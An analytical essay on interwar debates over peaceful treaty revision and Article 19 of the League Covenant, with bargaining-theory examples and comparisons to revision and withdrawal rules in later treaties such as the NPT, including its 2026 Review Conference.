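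Tim Mason objected in 1964 that the diplomatic papers Taylor relied on leave out the pressures inside the Nazi regime, above all the strain that rearmament put on the economy. Adam Tooze's *The Wages of Destruction* (2006) makes a different economic argument, that by 1939 Germany was near the limit of what it could spend while its opponents were catching up, which gave Hitler a reason to fight soon. The same reasoning appears in Hossbach's record. If it is right, the timing of the war depended on the arms race, and a fairer treaty would not have changed that timing.

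Recent historians have put even less blame on Versailles. Zara Steiner, in *The Lights that Failed* (2005), judged the treaty flawed but did not think it made another war inevitable, and put more weight on the collapse of cooperation between 1929 and 1933. Richard Overy's *Blood and Ruins* (2021) treats the wars of Germany, Italy and Japan as a last attempt to build territorial empires of the old kind. This explains why Italy and Japan, victors in 1918, behaved like defeated Germany, which the theory of blocked revision cannot explain. It also fits Kunz's observation in 1939 that French writers on peaceful change mostly discussed the revision of treaties, while German writers had in mind a new organisation of Europe or of the world.

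Patrick Cohrs's account is closer to Attlee's. In *The Unfinished Peace after World War I* (2006), he argues that Britain, Germany, France and the United States were building a workable system of accommodation in the second half of the 1920s, but that it was still too incomplete to survive the depression. On this view, the settlement's defenders were willing to change it but moved too slowly.

### Where the claim holds

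The claim that blocked revision caused the turn to force fails for Japan and Italy, whose governments wanted territory that no revision of the 1919 settlement would have given them and which they had ample chances to discuss. It is a strong explanation of why Hungary allied itself with Germany. For Germany before 1933, it is moderately persuasive on reparations and weak on frontiers.

Blocked revision explains very little of Hitler's decision to go to war, since he wanted land that no one had taken from Germany. But it helps explain why he got so far before anyone resisted. Until March 1939 each of his demands resembled one that a reasonable German might have made: an army like other countries', control of the Rhineland, union with Austria, and self-determination for the Sudeten Germans. British ministers who had thought for years that the treaties were unfair found it hard to risk war to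 defend them. If the worst terms had already been corrected, Hitler would not have had this advantage. Britain gave Poland its guarantee on 31 March 1939, sixteen days after he entered Prague.

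## What a credible revision mechanism requires

The League would have needed a credible revision mechanism to correct the worst terms of the peace treaties before Hitler could exploit them. A mechanism is credible if a dissatisfied state with a good case can expect it to change the terms, even when the states that benefit from them object. In the 1930s, lawyers, historians and economists argued at length about whether such a mechanism was possible. They called their subject "peaceful change", meaning the alteration of states' rights and possessions without war.

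Participants in the interwar debate on peaceful change agreed that it was needed, but on little else. *'Peaceful change' in International Relations* (Kristensen, 2019) divides the methods they discussed into political, legal-institutional and communitarian ones, the last of which relied on building a community between states. Their motives also differed. According to *Hans Morgenthau, Peaceful Change, and the Origins of American Realism* (Imlay, 2024), Germans and Italians mostly wanted to justify particular demands, the British and French debated whether to satisfy them, and Americans asked more generally what drove international conflict.

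### Lauterpacht and the missing legislature

Hersch Lauterpacht, an international lawyer at the London School of Economics, took the most demanding view. In a 1933 treatise he called the conflict between stability and change a central problem of legal philosophy but, as Imlay notes, advised his readers not to put peaceful change in the foreground. He returned to peaceful change in 1937, in one of the London lectures collected in Webster, Toynbee and colleagues' *Peaceful change* (1937).

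Lauterpacht argued that lasting peaceful change required an international legislature, or at least a body whose changes to the law states had a legal duty to accept. A parliament, he pointed out, can limit rents even if every landlord objects, and the landlords have to obey. No body had this power over states, so a treaty could change only if the states that gained from it agreed. Article 19 fell far short of what he thought necessary because it only let the Assembly advise.

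This explains much of what happened at Geneva, but it was not a practical proposal. In 1929 League members had refused even to set up a committee to study Article 19, so they were unlikely to let a majority vote transfer their territory. Frederick Schuman, an American political scientist, nevertheless argued for a single federal "super-state", beginning with a union of the United States and the British Commonwealth. He could not see how rival sovereign states would otherwise give up power politics.

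A legislature might not have been enough either. Kratochwil (1998), in *Politics, Norms and Peaceful Change*, points out that central governments do not guarantee political stability, as civil wars show. A parliament can outvote a province without persuading it to accept the result. But Lauterpacht's narrower point still holds that if the beneficiary must always consent, the only changes that happen are those it can tolerate. Between 1924 and 1938, these did not include giving up inhabited land in Europe.

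Hans Morgenthau, a German jurist who later became a leading theorist of power politics in the United States, ran into the same difficulty. In 1933 he argued that international law tended to stand still while the balance of power kept shifting. A state whose power had outgrown its legal rights might use force to gain rights that matched its power. Morgenthau wanted legal rules "elastic" enough to prevent this, but Imlay finds that he never made clear what those rules would be.

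### Carr's comparison with strikes

The historian E. H. Carr thought that a world legislature could work only after a world political order existed, and that its advocates had this sequence backwards. A parliament can change the law, he reasoned, because there is already a political order with the power to enforce its decisions and a population that mostly accepts them. Carr discussed the problem in a chapter of *The Twenty Years' Crisis*, which went to press in July 1939. The chapter, later reissued as Carr (2016), *Peaceful Change*, begins with Edmund Burke's warning about a state "without the means of some change".

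Carr's model for peaceful change was industrial relations. Workers won better terms by striking or threatening to strike, and employers made concessions to avoid a fight. After enough of these contests, both sides became willing to use conciliation and arbitration. Carr thought change between states would have to develop in the same way. Rights had to change as power shifted, and the satisfied states should bargain away what they could no longer hold before anyone fought over it. But he thought a settlement needed some shared sense of what was reasonable as well as power.

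This fairly describes the agreements at Montreux and Salonika, where governments gave up restrictions they could no longer easily enforce, but it is less helpful on frontiers. An employer who grants a wage rise need not fear that the workers will use the money to seize the factory, because the police would stop them. Poland could not count on similar protection if it gave up the Corridor. Such bargaining also gives every claimant a reason to make threats, as Miller had warned in 1919.

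### Webster, Toynbee and Dulles on the cost of refusal

Charles Webster, a diplomatic historian, opened the London lectures by asking what the problem of peaceful change was. Kristensen distinguishes a negative conception of it, roughly the avoidance of war, from a positive one, which aimed at a better order. Bolivia's claim to a coast mattered under the positive conception because Bolivia might have been treated unjustly, but it hardly mattered under the negative one because Bolivia was too weak to start a serious war over it.

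The title of Arnold Toynbee's 1936 article, *Peaceful Change or War?*, suggests that every refusal to revise a treaty was a step towards war. This fitted a rearming Germany much better than it fitted Hungary. Hungary's neighbours refused it treaty revision for eighteen years without a war, because Hungary could not fight them.

John Foster Dulles, an American lawyer who had served at the Paris Peace Conference and later became secretary of state, also thought that a rigid settlement would cause trouble later. In *America's Role in World Affairs*, he argued that the French and Russian revolutions had taught governments to keep conditions from becoming "rigid and fixed" to the advantage of one class. He thought nations had no comparable way to keep conditions from becoming fixed among themselves, and that each government used its power exclusively for its own people.

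Dulles developed the argument in *War, Peace and Change* (1939), which divided countries into "dynamic" and "static" nations. He expected the dynamic ones to moderate their demands and the static ones to accept sacrifices. According to *The Expansionists' Claims*, an August 1939 review in The Spectator, he considered Article 19 the only attempt at a political solution, and a complete failure. He still saw no alternative to its principle, and wanted the League or some other international body to put it into practice.

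The reviewer thought this unfair to the League because Germany, Italy and Japan could have invoked Article 19 while they were members, and "can hardly complain of failing to receive benefit" if they never asked for any. This is a good reply to Japan and Italy, but a weaker one to Germany, which had reason to expect that an appeal under the article would fail.

The Spectator raised a better objection by asking what made a nation dynamic. A dictator could use propaganda to make a people appear dynamic, and Dulles offered no way to tell that appearance from a real need. The reviewer also pointed out that a claim to territory is a claim to rule the people who live there, and cited events in Czechoslovakia.

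Both Dulles and his reviewer hoped that lower barriers to trade and migration would make frontiers matter less. The League's committee on raw materials had recommended something similar in 1937. The advice made economic sense, but cheaper imports would not have made Poland feel safer about giving up the Corridor.

### Dunn's report and the Paris conference of 1937

Frederick Dunn, a Yale professor, doubted that any of this would work. He wrote a report, also called *Peaceful Change* (1937), for an American committee that Dulles chaired. In *The International Studies Conference, peaceful change, and the transformation of international studies*, Imlay (2025) considers it the clearest summary of the debate.

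Dunn examined three ways of organising the world. A world government could order changes and enforce them, but it would need elections, courts and police, and he dismissed it as utopian. International organisations such as the League had failed to bring about peaceful change, and he saw little reason to expect more from a replacement. The third was a world of separate states relying on "self-help", which he thought already existed. In such a world, governments judge every proposal first by its effect on their relative power, and nobody can expect them to weaken themselves voluntarily.

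Dunn thought new procedures treated only the symptoms. They would work if nations were more rational or less nationalistic, but he added, "If they were, the procedures would not be necessary." This goes too far, because even people who are willing to compromise need to know whom to ask, what to prove and who decides. Dunn's own premise also leaves more room for revision than he allowed, because some changes do not weaken the state that agrees to them. Britain let Turkey fortify the Straits in 1936 partly because it wanted Turkey's friendship against Italy. Dunn's argument explains Poland's refusal to discuss the Corridor much better than it explains Britain's decision.

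Governments and scholars had a chance to answer Dunn at the International Studies Conference. Founded in 1928 and loosely connected to the League, it brought together institutions from different countries that studied international affairs. The American members had pressed it to take up peaceful change at a meeting in London in June 1935. Allen Dulles, John Foster's brother, said there that Americans suspected collective security of being a scheme to "maintain a particular status quo rather than to maintain the peace".

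About 150 people from some twenty countries met in Paris for a week in the summer of 1937. The American committee had prepared long reports, and all the delegations received Dunn's in advance. The preparatory work covered population and colonies, markets and raw materials, and legal and political procedure. John Foster Dulles chaired the four study sessions.

Many participants thought the results meagre. Maurice Bourquin, the Belgian jurist who summed up the proceedings, offered "Stability on the one hand, movement on the other". Vera Micheles Dean, one of the Americans, complained that delegates from other countries tended to adopt their governments' official views and that there was no real discussion of the living issues. Dulles told the Rockefeller Foundation, which had helped pay for the work, that he doubted the conference was worth the money. The foundation stopped funding the other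 national committees. Late that year the conference chose economic policy as its next subject, and James Shotwell, the chairman of the American committee, resigned in protest.

The Americans were less impartial than some of them believed. Before the Paris conference, Malcolm Davis of the Carnegie Endowment had written that most delegates would come from states that wanted to keep what they had or get more, and that only Americans could be comparatively disinterested. But the United States had high tariffs and strict limits on immigration, both of which were on the agenda. Afterward, Raymond Leslie Buell of the Foreign Policy Association suggested that Americans ask which of their own economic policies ought to change.

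Imlay concludes from this debate that revising the international order peacefully and voluntarily proved impractical, and he asks whether the idea is a useful way to approach present-day politics. His conclusion is sound for disputed territory but too broad for reparations, bases and arms, which governments did revise by agreement. The Paris conference proves little either way, because its members could not offer territory or guarantees on behalf of their governments and so could not test any procedure that mattered.

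### How Munich discredited the idea

Fifteen months later, four governments transferred a large part of Czechoslovakia to Germany without war. In the first edition of *The Twenty Years' Crisis*, Carr judged that the negotiations leading to Munich had come closer than anything else in recent years to settling a major issue by peaceful change. He thought that if Germany's power made the loss of the territory inevitable, it was better for this to happen at a conference than in a war. He removed this judgement from the 1946 edition.

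The passage followed from his theory, since he considered yielding to a threat a normal part of bargaining. Lauterpacht could not have accepted Munich on the same grounds, because no legal body had decided anything. For most people, however, peaceful change became hard to separate from appeasement, the policy of satisfying a threatening state by concessions, and "appeasement" was now a term of abuse. Kristensen (2021), in *Peaceful Change after the World Wars*, counts this confusion among the reasons scholars neglected peaceful change after 1945.

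He also gives reasons unrelated to Munich. The United States and the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons and were more interested in stabilising the order between them than in changing it. Article 14 of the United Nations Charter did give the General Assembly a power to recommend the peaceful adjustment of situations, but there was no longer much debate about how to make such a power work.

### Five requirements

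The arguments of interwar writers and the fate of the actual claims together suggest five requirements for a working procedure, though no interwar writer drew up an agreed list. These requirements apply to disputes over arms or money as well as land, but land is the hardest test.

A credible revision mechanism must let a state with a grievance get a hearing without its opponent's permission and without serious punishment for asking. Article 19 partly met this requirement. The 1929 resolution confirmed that a member could apply on its own, but it made an application look almost like an offence.

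A revision mechanism needs a standard that lets someone outside the dispute tell a good claim from a bad one. Morgenthau doubted in 1935 that fairness could serve as the test, because no legal order could be fair to everyone. But a standard can be narrower than fairness. Bankers, for example, could at least use figures to argue about Germany's capacity to pay reparations. Article 19's tests were whether a treaty had become "inapplicable", which the Assembly never defined, and whether conditions might endanger peace, which favoured claimants who could cause trouble.

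**The state that benefits from a treaty must not be able to veto its revision alone.** This is a weaker form of Lauterpacht's point. The state holding the land can still have a vote, and the rules can require a large majority, such as the three-fourths in Wilson's draft. Great powers could use any rule that lets one state be outvoted to carve up a small one, but a high threshold reduces that risk without restoring the single veto. Article 19 failed this test on the strict reading of the unanimity rule, and the Assembly never adopted a more generous reading.

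A credible revision mechanism must give a successful claim some effect even if the losing state objects. At its strongest, the mechanism would change the treaty terms themselves. A milder version would make the losing state forfeit the other members' protection, as in Cecil's discarded proposal of 1919. Article 19 provided for neither.

A credible revision mechanism must give a state that concedes something good reason to think it can keep the rest. This is the core of both Dunn's objection and the French arguments of 1933. Article 19 gave no such assurance, and Article 10 was too weak to supply it. Even the specific guarantee that Britain and France offered Czechoslovakia at Munich did not save the country.

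| Requirement | Article 19 | Interwar arrangement that came closer |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Partly met | Turkey's request to the Straits signatories, 1936 |
| Usable standard | Hardly met | Germany's capacity to pay reparations |
| No veto for the beneficiary alone | Not met on the strict reading | The Council's majority decisions on the Saar |
| Effect | Not met | The transfer of the Saar after the vote |
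| Security for the state that concedes | Not met | Locarno, for the Rhine frontier only |

The right-hand column shows that governments of the time could meet each of the five requirements. But they never combined all five in one procedure for land that a state wanted to keep. The Saar procedure came closest, but France was not giving up its own territory there.

Some of the requirements make others harder to meet. The easier it is to outvote a state, the more protection it will want before it accepts the procedure. A mechanism that could actually revise treaties but offered no security would have frightened Romania more than Article 19 did, and Romania would have had good reason to stay out of it. Improving only the Assembly's voting rule might therefore have made the article more effective but led fewer states to sign it.

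### Why a fixed share fails

Later theorists of war explained more exactly why security matters so much. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the American political scientist James Fearon argued that because war is destructive, two sides that know roughly who would win should be able to find a settlement that leaves each better off than fighting. One reason they may fail is a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger cannot bind itself not to demand more later, so the other side has little reason to trust a bargain made today.

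A small example shows why shifts in power strain a treaty. Suppose two states divide something worth 100, such as the revenue of a border region. Either can start a war, which costs each side 10, and the winner takes everything. The riser, the weaker state that will later grow, at first has a 0.3 chance of winning, so war is worth 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 to it on average. A treaty gives it a share of 30, so it prefers the treaty.

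The riser then builds up its industry and army until its chance of winning is 0.6. War is now worth an average of 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to the riser, but the treaty still gives it only 30, so it does better by fighting unless the terms change. The other state's chance of winning has fallen to 0.4, so war is worth an average of 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to that state. It does better by conceding a share of 50 and keeping the remaining 50.

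| | Riser's chance of winning is 0.3 | Riser's chance of winning is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of war to the riser | 20 | 50 |
| Value of war to the other state | 60 | 30 |
| Shares for the riser that neither side would fight to change | 20 to 40 | 50 to 70 |
| Fixed treaty share of 30 | Holds | The riser prefers war |

This is the simplest argument for revision, and it comes close to Carr's view that rights must follow power. It holds whether or not the original treaty was unjust, because even a share that everyone thought fair at the start would fail in the same way once the riser became strong enough. The example shows only what the other state has to offer to avoid a war, not that the riser deserves 50.

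The table also shows a limit on what a court or legislature could achieve without force behind it. Suppose an impartial body examines the dispute at the later date. If it awards the riser 40, the riser still gains by fighting, however good the body's reasons. If it awards the riser 75, the other state keeps only 25 and would rather fight for 30. Both sides prefer any award between 50 and 70 to war, but they need some way to choose one, and a usable standard could provide it.

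In practice, neither side knows the chances so exactly. Fearon's other main explanation for war is that governments have private information about their strength and a reason to exaggerate it. A rising state with a 0.6 chance of winning may claim 0.8 and demand 70. The other state may suspect a bluff and refuse even 50. An inquiry can count schools or check a debtor's accounts, but willingness to fight is harder to measure. Hitler was not bluffing in 1938 when he insisted he would attack Czechoslovakia, but his opponents could not be sure.

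Ceding territory adds another difficulty because it can shift the balance of power. If the share of 50 includes a railway or a line of hills, the transfer may raise the rising state's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.8. War would then be worth 70 to that state, so it could demand another 20. Fearon applied this argument to Finland, which refused Soviet demands for land near Leningrad in 1939, in part because it feared what the Soviet Union would ask for next. The French ministers who worried in 1933 about the military value of border districts had made much the same point.

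### When the weakening side prefers war

The argument so far assumes that the other state waits for the rising state to grow and then decides what to concede. But it might attack earlier, while it is still stronger. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), the political scientist Robert Powell showed that large and rapid shifts in power can lead to such an attack even when both sides fully understand the situation.

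Now suppose the example has two periods, with 100 to divide in each. The rising state's chance of winning a war is 0.3 in the first period and higher in the second. A war in the first period settles both, so the winner takes 200, but each side still loses 10 by fighting. The other state has a 0.7 chance of winning in the first period, so fighting then is worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to it.

If the other state waits, it can get at most the whole 100 in the first period. In the second, it has to leave the riser at least what the riser could gain by war. If the riser's chance of winning reaches 0.6, war is worth 50 to it, so the other state gets at most 100 + 50 = 150 over the two periods, and waiting can be better than fighting. If the riser's chance reaches 0.9, war is worth 80 to it, so the other state gets at most 100 + 20 = 120 and does better by fighting at once.

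| Riser's chance in the second period | Least the riser will accept then | Most the other state can get by waiting | Value of fighting at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50 | 150 | 130 |
| 0.8 | 70 | 130 | 130 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 120 | 130 |

The rising state would like to avoid this war. It could promise to take only 60 in the second period, which would leave the other state with up to 140. But once its chance of winning has reached 0.9, it can get 80 by threatening to fight, and nothing forces it to keep its promise. Germany's neighbours doubted Stresemann's assurances, and later Hitler's, for the same reason. A procedure that gives each state what it would win in a war at its current power does not help, because that is the outcome the weakening state fears.

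Even in the case of 0.6, the figure of 150 holds only if the riser takes nothing in the first period. If the riser keeps its treaty share of 30, the other state gets only 70 + 50 = 120 and again prefers to fight at once. To prevent this, the riser has to give back at least 10 of its 30 while it is still weak. Very few revisionist governments would have survived such a proposal at home.

Revision therefore removes a rising state's motive for war, but not always that of the state losing ground. Rumours circulated in 1933 that Józef Piłsudski, Poland's leader, had sounded out France about a preventive war on Germany, though historians still disagree about whether he did. Hitler reasoned similarly in November 1937, but he saw Germany as the state whose lead would shrink.

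The example suggests one reason why France and Poland did not attack Germany in 1933. If each side loses 20 by fighting instead of 10, fighting at once is worth only 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120. If the rising state's chance of winning later is 0.9, war is then worth 70 to it, so the other state can get up to 100 + 30 = 130 by waiting. Governments that remembered the First World War had reason to expect very heavy losses. A state also has less to gain from an early war if its rival grows slowly, because each year's loss is small compared with the damage of fighting.

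An outside guarantee could also make waiting safer for the weakening state. Suppose the cost is again 10, and other powers promise to help defend whatever that state keeps. If their promise lowers the riser's later chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.7, a later war is worth 60 to the riser. The weakening state can then get up to 140 by waiting, compared with the 130 it expects from fighting at once. The riser's share still doubles, from 30 to 60.

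If the same guarantee becomes too strong, it weakens the case for conceding anything. If other powers promised enough help to hold the rising power's chance of winning a war at 0.3, the old share of 30 would remain acceptable to it, and its opponent could refuse revision without risking war. France sought a position close to this in the 1920s. A guarantor that wanted both peace and revision would have had to promise to defend the new line but refuse to defend the old one indefinitely. Britain was not willing to make that offer on Germany's eastern frontier before Munich.

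## Revision and exit rules in other security treaties

A guarantee of the kind Britain withheld before Munich places a heavy burden on the state that gives it. Governments negotiating security treaties have mostly relied on less demanding provisions, such as an expiry date, a review conference or a right to withdraw. These rules determine who can propose a change, who can block it and how a dissatisfied party can leave.

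### The Washington Naval Treaty

In February 1922 Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed at Washington to limit their battleships and aircraft carriers. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The Japanese navy had wanted seven tenths of the American total but settled for six tenths, partly because the British and Americans promised not to fortify most of their island possessions in the western Pacific.

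Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, a power that thought changed circumstances had affected its naval security could call the other four to a conference, which was much easier than getting a request through the League Assembly. But the conference could amend the treaty only by mutual agreement, so the United States could refuse Japan a higher ratio for as long as the treaty lasted. The treaty was to run until at least the end of 1936, and any of the five powers could end it for all of them on that date or later by giving two years' notice.

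Japan tried negotiation first. At the London naval conference in 1930, it won roughly seven tenths of American strength in smaller warships overall, including equality in submarines but only about six tenths in heavy cruisers. Naval officers attacked the government for accepting this, and a nationalist shot the prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, that November. In talks in late 1934, Japan asked to replace the ratios with one upper limit for all navies. The Americans and British refused, and Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934. Less than three years later it laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the size the treaty had allowed.

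The ratio only partly resembles the fixed treaty share that a rising state outgrows. American industry was many times larger than Japan's, so without a treaty the United States could build even further ahead. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who accepted the ratio in 1922, had made this argument. By leaving the treaty, Japan gave up a limit on a stronger rival. By 1934 it had also occupied Manchuria and given notice that it would leave the League, so a ratio of seven tenths might not have kept it in the treaty. The notice rule still gave the other powers two years' public warning.

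### How "revision of treaties" stayed out of the UN Charter

The great powers' 1944 draft for the United Nations did not mention respect for treaties or their revision. Bolivia, which had asked the League for help in 1920 and 1921, went to the San Francisco conference of 1945 hoping to add a provision on revision to the draft. *La participación de Bolivia en la Conferencia de San Francisco de 1945*, by Guzmán Escobari, gives Bolivia's side. Chile sent 27 people and Bolivia nine, but the Bolivians raised revision in all four main commissions. A Chilean delegate compared his work to running along a riverbank and closing one breach after another.

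Chile wanted respect for treaties to be one of the new organisation's Principles. The conference put it in the preamble instead, and voted 28 to 4 against a Bolivian proposal to leave out the word "treaties". Bolivia did better on procedure. Its ambassador in Washington, Víctor Andrade, used his friendships with American officials to become chairman of the committee on the General Assembly's political powers. He then collected letters from the other chairmen agreeing that his committee should deal with revision. The Chilean delegate complained that the subject had come back "in an apparently magical way", but lost the vote to move it elsewhere, 23 to 9.

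The American senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed letting the UN General Assembly recommend measures for situations arising from any treaty. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, objected that this contradicted state sovereignty. He also argued, with French and Chilean support, that a power like Nazi Germany could use such a clause to start another war of conquest. Vandenberg dropped the reference to treaties at a private meeting of the four sponsoring powers. The text they agreed on became Article 14 of the Charter. It allows the Assembly to recommend measures for the peaceful adjustment of any situation, "regardless of origin", that it thinks likely to harm friendly relations. Brazil and Mexico withdrew their own amendments on revision. The committee refused by 37 votes to 6 to send Egypt's amendment back for redrafting, effectively defeating it.

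Both sides claimed to have won. Vandenberg told the committee that the Assembly could still make recommendations about a situation caused by a treaty, while Chile said the Charter ruled out treaty revision completely. Vandenberg had the better reading, because "regardless of origin" makes no exception for treaties. One Bolivian delegate preferred the new wording to an explicit revision clause, since Bolivia would no longer have to argue about how it had lost its coast.

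Article 14 of the UN Charter improved on Article 19. A claimant does not have to show that a treaty has become "inapplicable", and two thirds of the members voting can adopt a recommendation on an important question, so a state that benefits from the treaty cannot veto it. But the Assembly can still only make recommendations, and normally not while the Security Council is dealing with the same matter. Guzmán Escobari thinks Bolivia could still use the article to bring Chile back to negotiations.

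The Charter also has no clause on leaving. Indonesia left anyway in January 1965, to protest Malaysia's election to the Security Council, and returned in September 1966.

### Boundary treaties and Article 62

Governments codifying treaty law in the 1960s had to decide how much of *rebus sic stantibus* to keep. *Fundamental Change of Circumstances* (Schwelb, 1969) examines the draft of what became Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A party can rely on a change only if it is fundamental, concerns circumstances that existed when the parties made the treaty, and was not foreseen by them. Those circumstances must have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations "still to be performed".

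Governments on both sides of the Cold War wanted the rule to be narrow. The draft said that a party may not invoke a change "unless" it meets these conditions. Venezuela proposed positive wording, but withdrew it after other delegations objected that it would turn an exception into the rule. No international court had general power to decide such claims, so a loose rule would have let each government judge its own case.

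Article 62 excludes any treaty "establishing a boundary". The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the article, explained in 1966 that without this exception the rule might become a source of dangerous friction instead of an instrument of peaceful change. The exclusion probably took little away from claimants like Hungary and Bolivia, because the doctrine had never applied well to completed transfers of land. But it settled the question in favour of the state holding the land and created no other procedure for moving a frontier.

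Article 62 provides a way out of a treaty but cannot produce better terms. Schwelb notes that Albania cited changed circumstances when it left the Warsaw Pact in September 1968, after the invasion of Czechoslovakia, and that France used similar arguments for leaving NATO's integrated command. No court examined either claim. In 1997, the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument that changed circumstances allowed it to end a 1977 treaty on dams along the Danube.

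### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's amendment rule

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 divides its members into two classes. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because each exploded a weapon before 1 January 1967. They must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty sets no date for it. All other members give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in return for a right to civilian nuclear technology.

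Under Article VIII of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), any party may propose an amendment, and a third of the parties can force a conference to consider it. The treaty has never been amended, however, and the requirements for approval are strict. A majority of all parties must approve, including every nuclear-weapon state and every other party that sits on the IAEA's Board of Governors when the amendment is circulated. The Board has 35 seats, so some thirty other governments also hold a veto at any one time. Those same states must then all ratify the amendment, and even after that it binds only the parties that accept it.

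The drafters took much of this rule from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Its amendment clause, which Hansard (1963) prints, gave a veto to the three original parties, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. In January 1991 a group of non-nuclear states used the clause to force a conference on banning underground tests as well. The amendment could not be adopted because the United States and Britain opposed it, and the conference ended with a vote to continue consultations. The clause had guaranteed these states a conference but not an amendment, and none of them left the treaty.

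India objected to the NPT from the start. It took part in the negotiations and wanted the nuclear powers to accept real limits on their own weapons. China had tested a bomb in October 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war, and the treaty's cut-off date let China qualify as a nuclear-weapon state but excluded any country that tested after that date. India refused to sign, exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and tested weapons in 1998. To admit India as a nuclear-weapon state, the parties would have to change the date, and any veto-holder could block the change.

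In 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology got round this by exempting India from their ban on nuclear trade with countries that do not accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. India put more of its civilian reactors under inspection and kept its weapons. It received much of what the NPT offers its members without joining, and countries that had given up the bomb could reasonably resent that.

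### The extension of 1995

The NPT could originally have expired. Article X required a conference after twenty-five years to decide, by majority, whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". The conference gave the states without nuclear weapons their best bargaining position, because the nuclear powers needed their votes.

Opponents of extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) indefinitely in 1995 feared that this would let the nuclear powers keep their arsenals forever, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995*. The association's *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* describes proposals from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, to renew the treaty for twenty-five years at a time. South Africa and Indonesia suggested making the treaty permanent in exchange for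 stronger five-yearly reviews and a set of principles for judging progress on disarmament.

According to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, Canada had signed up at least 90 states, more than half the parties, for indefinite extension by the third week. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, avoided a divisive vote by asking delegates to agree only that a majority existed. The decision of 11 May 1995, in "The World and Japan" Database (1995), uses that wording. A separate resolution on the Middle East helped win over the Arab states. The Acronym Institute estimates that without these additional decisions, as many as a third of the parties might have refused to agree.

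According to FAS's *1995 Review and Extension Conference*, Tanzania's delegate said he had joined the compromise "with understandable reluctance" because continuing the treaty unchanged would perpetuate its inequalities. His concern was justified, because the extension was legally binding and final, while the promises that accompanied it were political and depended on later conferences. The non-nuclear states could no longer threaten to let the treaty lapse.

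### Withdrawal and the 2026 Review Conference

A party may leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the other parties and the UN Security Council, but nobody has to approve its reasons.

North Korea is the only state that has used this clause. It gave notice in March 1993, after the IAEA demanded access to two suspected nuclear waste sites, and suspended the notice a day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that one more day's notice was enough. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The other parties have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid, and the usual count of 191 parties still includes North Korea. Its case has little to do with the amendment rule, since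 it proposed no amendment and inspectors had already found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium.

The remaining members can raise complaints at the review conferences. Article VIII does not require unanimity there, but in practice the parties adopt a final document only if nobody objects. Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) reports that they last adopted one in 2010. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on banning weapons of mass destruction from the Middle East, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

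The 2026 conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May, during a war that began in February with American and Israeli air strikes on Iran. Negotiators repeatedly cut the text to make it acceptable. They dropped a reference to Iran's "non-compliance", a passage on North Korea, and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a replacement for their expired arms treaty, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, still found no consensus and did not put the document forward.

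Viet said that a paragraph stating Iran could never seek nuclear weapons was "a very important reason" for the failure of the 2026 NPT Review Conference. According to diplomats cited in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

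Commentators disagree about how much depended on that quarrel. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that a single regional issue caused the deadlock, as in 2015 and 2022, and that review conferences should not focus on such issues. But Viet also mentioned difficulties with other sections. Six months later Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, described continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. Deleting the paragraph on Iran might therefore not have saved the document. The failure changed no state's legal obligations, though Viet called it "disastrous for this regime".

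Iran could become the second state to leave the NPT. In March 2026 members of its parliament introduced an urgent withdrawal bill, and Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* quotes a parliamentary spokesman as saying the treaty "has brought us no benefit" because it had not protected Iran from attack. He added that Iran's policy of not seeking nuclear weapons was unchanged. On 23 November a senior lawmaker said parliament would pass a law quickly once the country's leadership decided to leave, according to TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*.

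The Iranian complaint concerns security more than revision. The lawmakers argue that Iran accepted inspections, yet two nuclear-armed states bombed the inspected sites. The United States calls Iran a "prolific treaty violator". AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that Iran has enriched uranium to near weapons grade and kept inspectors out of sites bombed in June 2025. An easier amendment rule would not resolve either complaint.

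### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is not a security treaty, but its revision rule goes much further. The parties first try to reach consensus on tightening the controls. If they fail, two thirds of those voting can adopt an "adjustment", as long as it has majorities among both the developing countries and the rest. The adjustment then binds every party, including those that voted against it, without new ratification.

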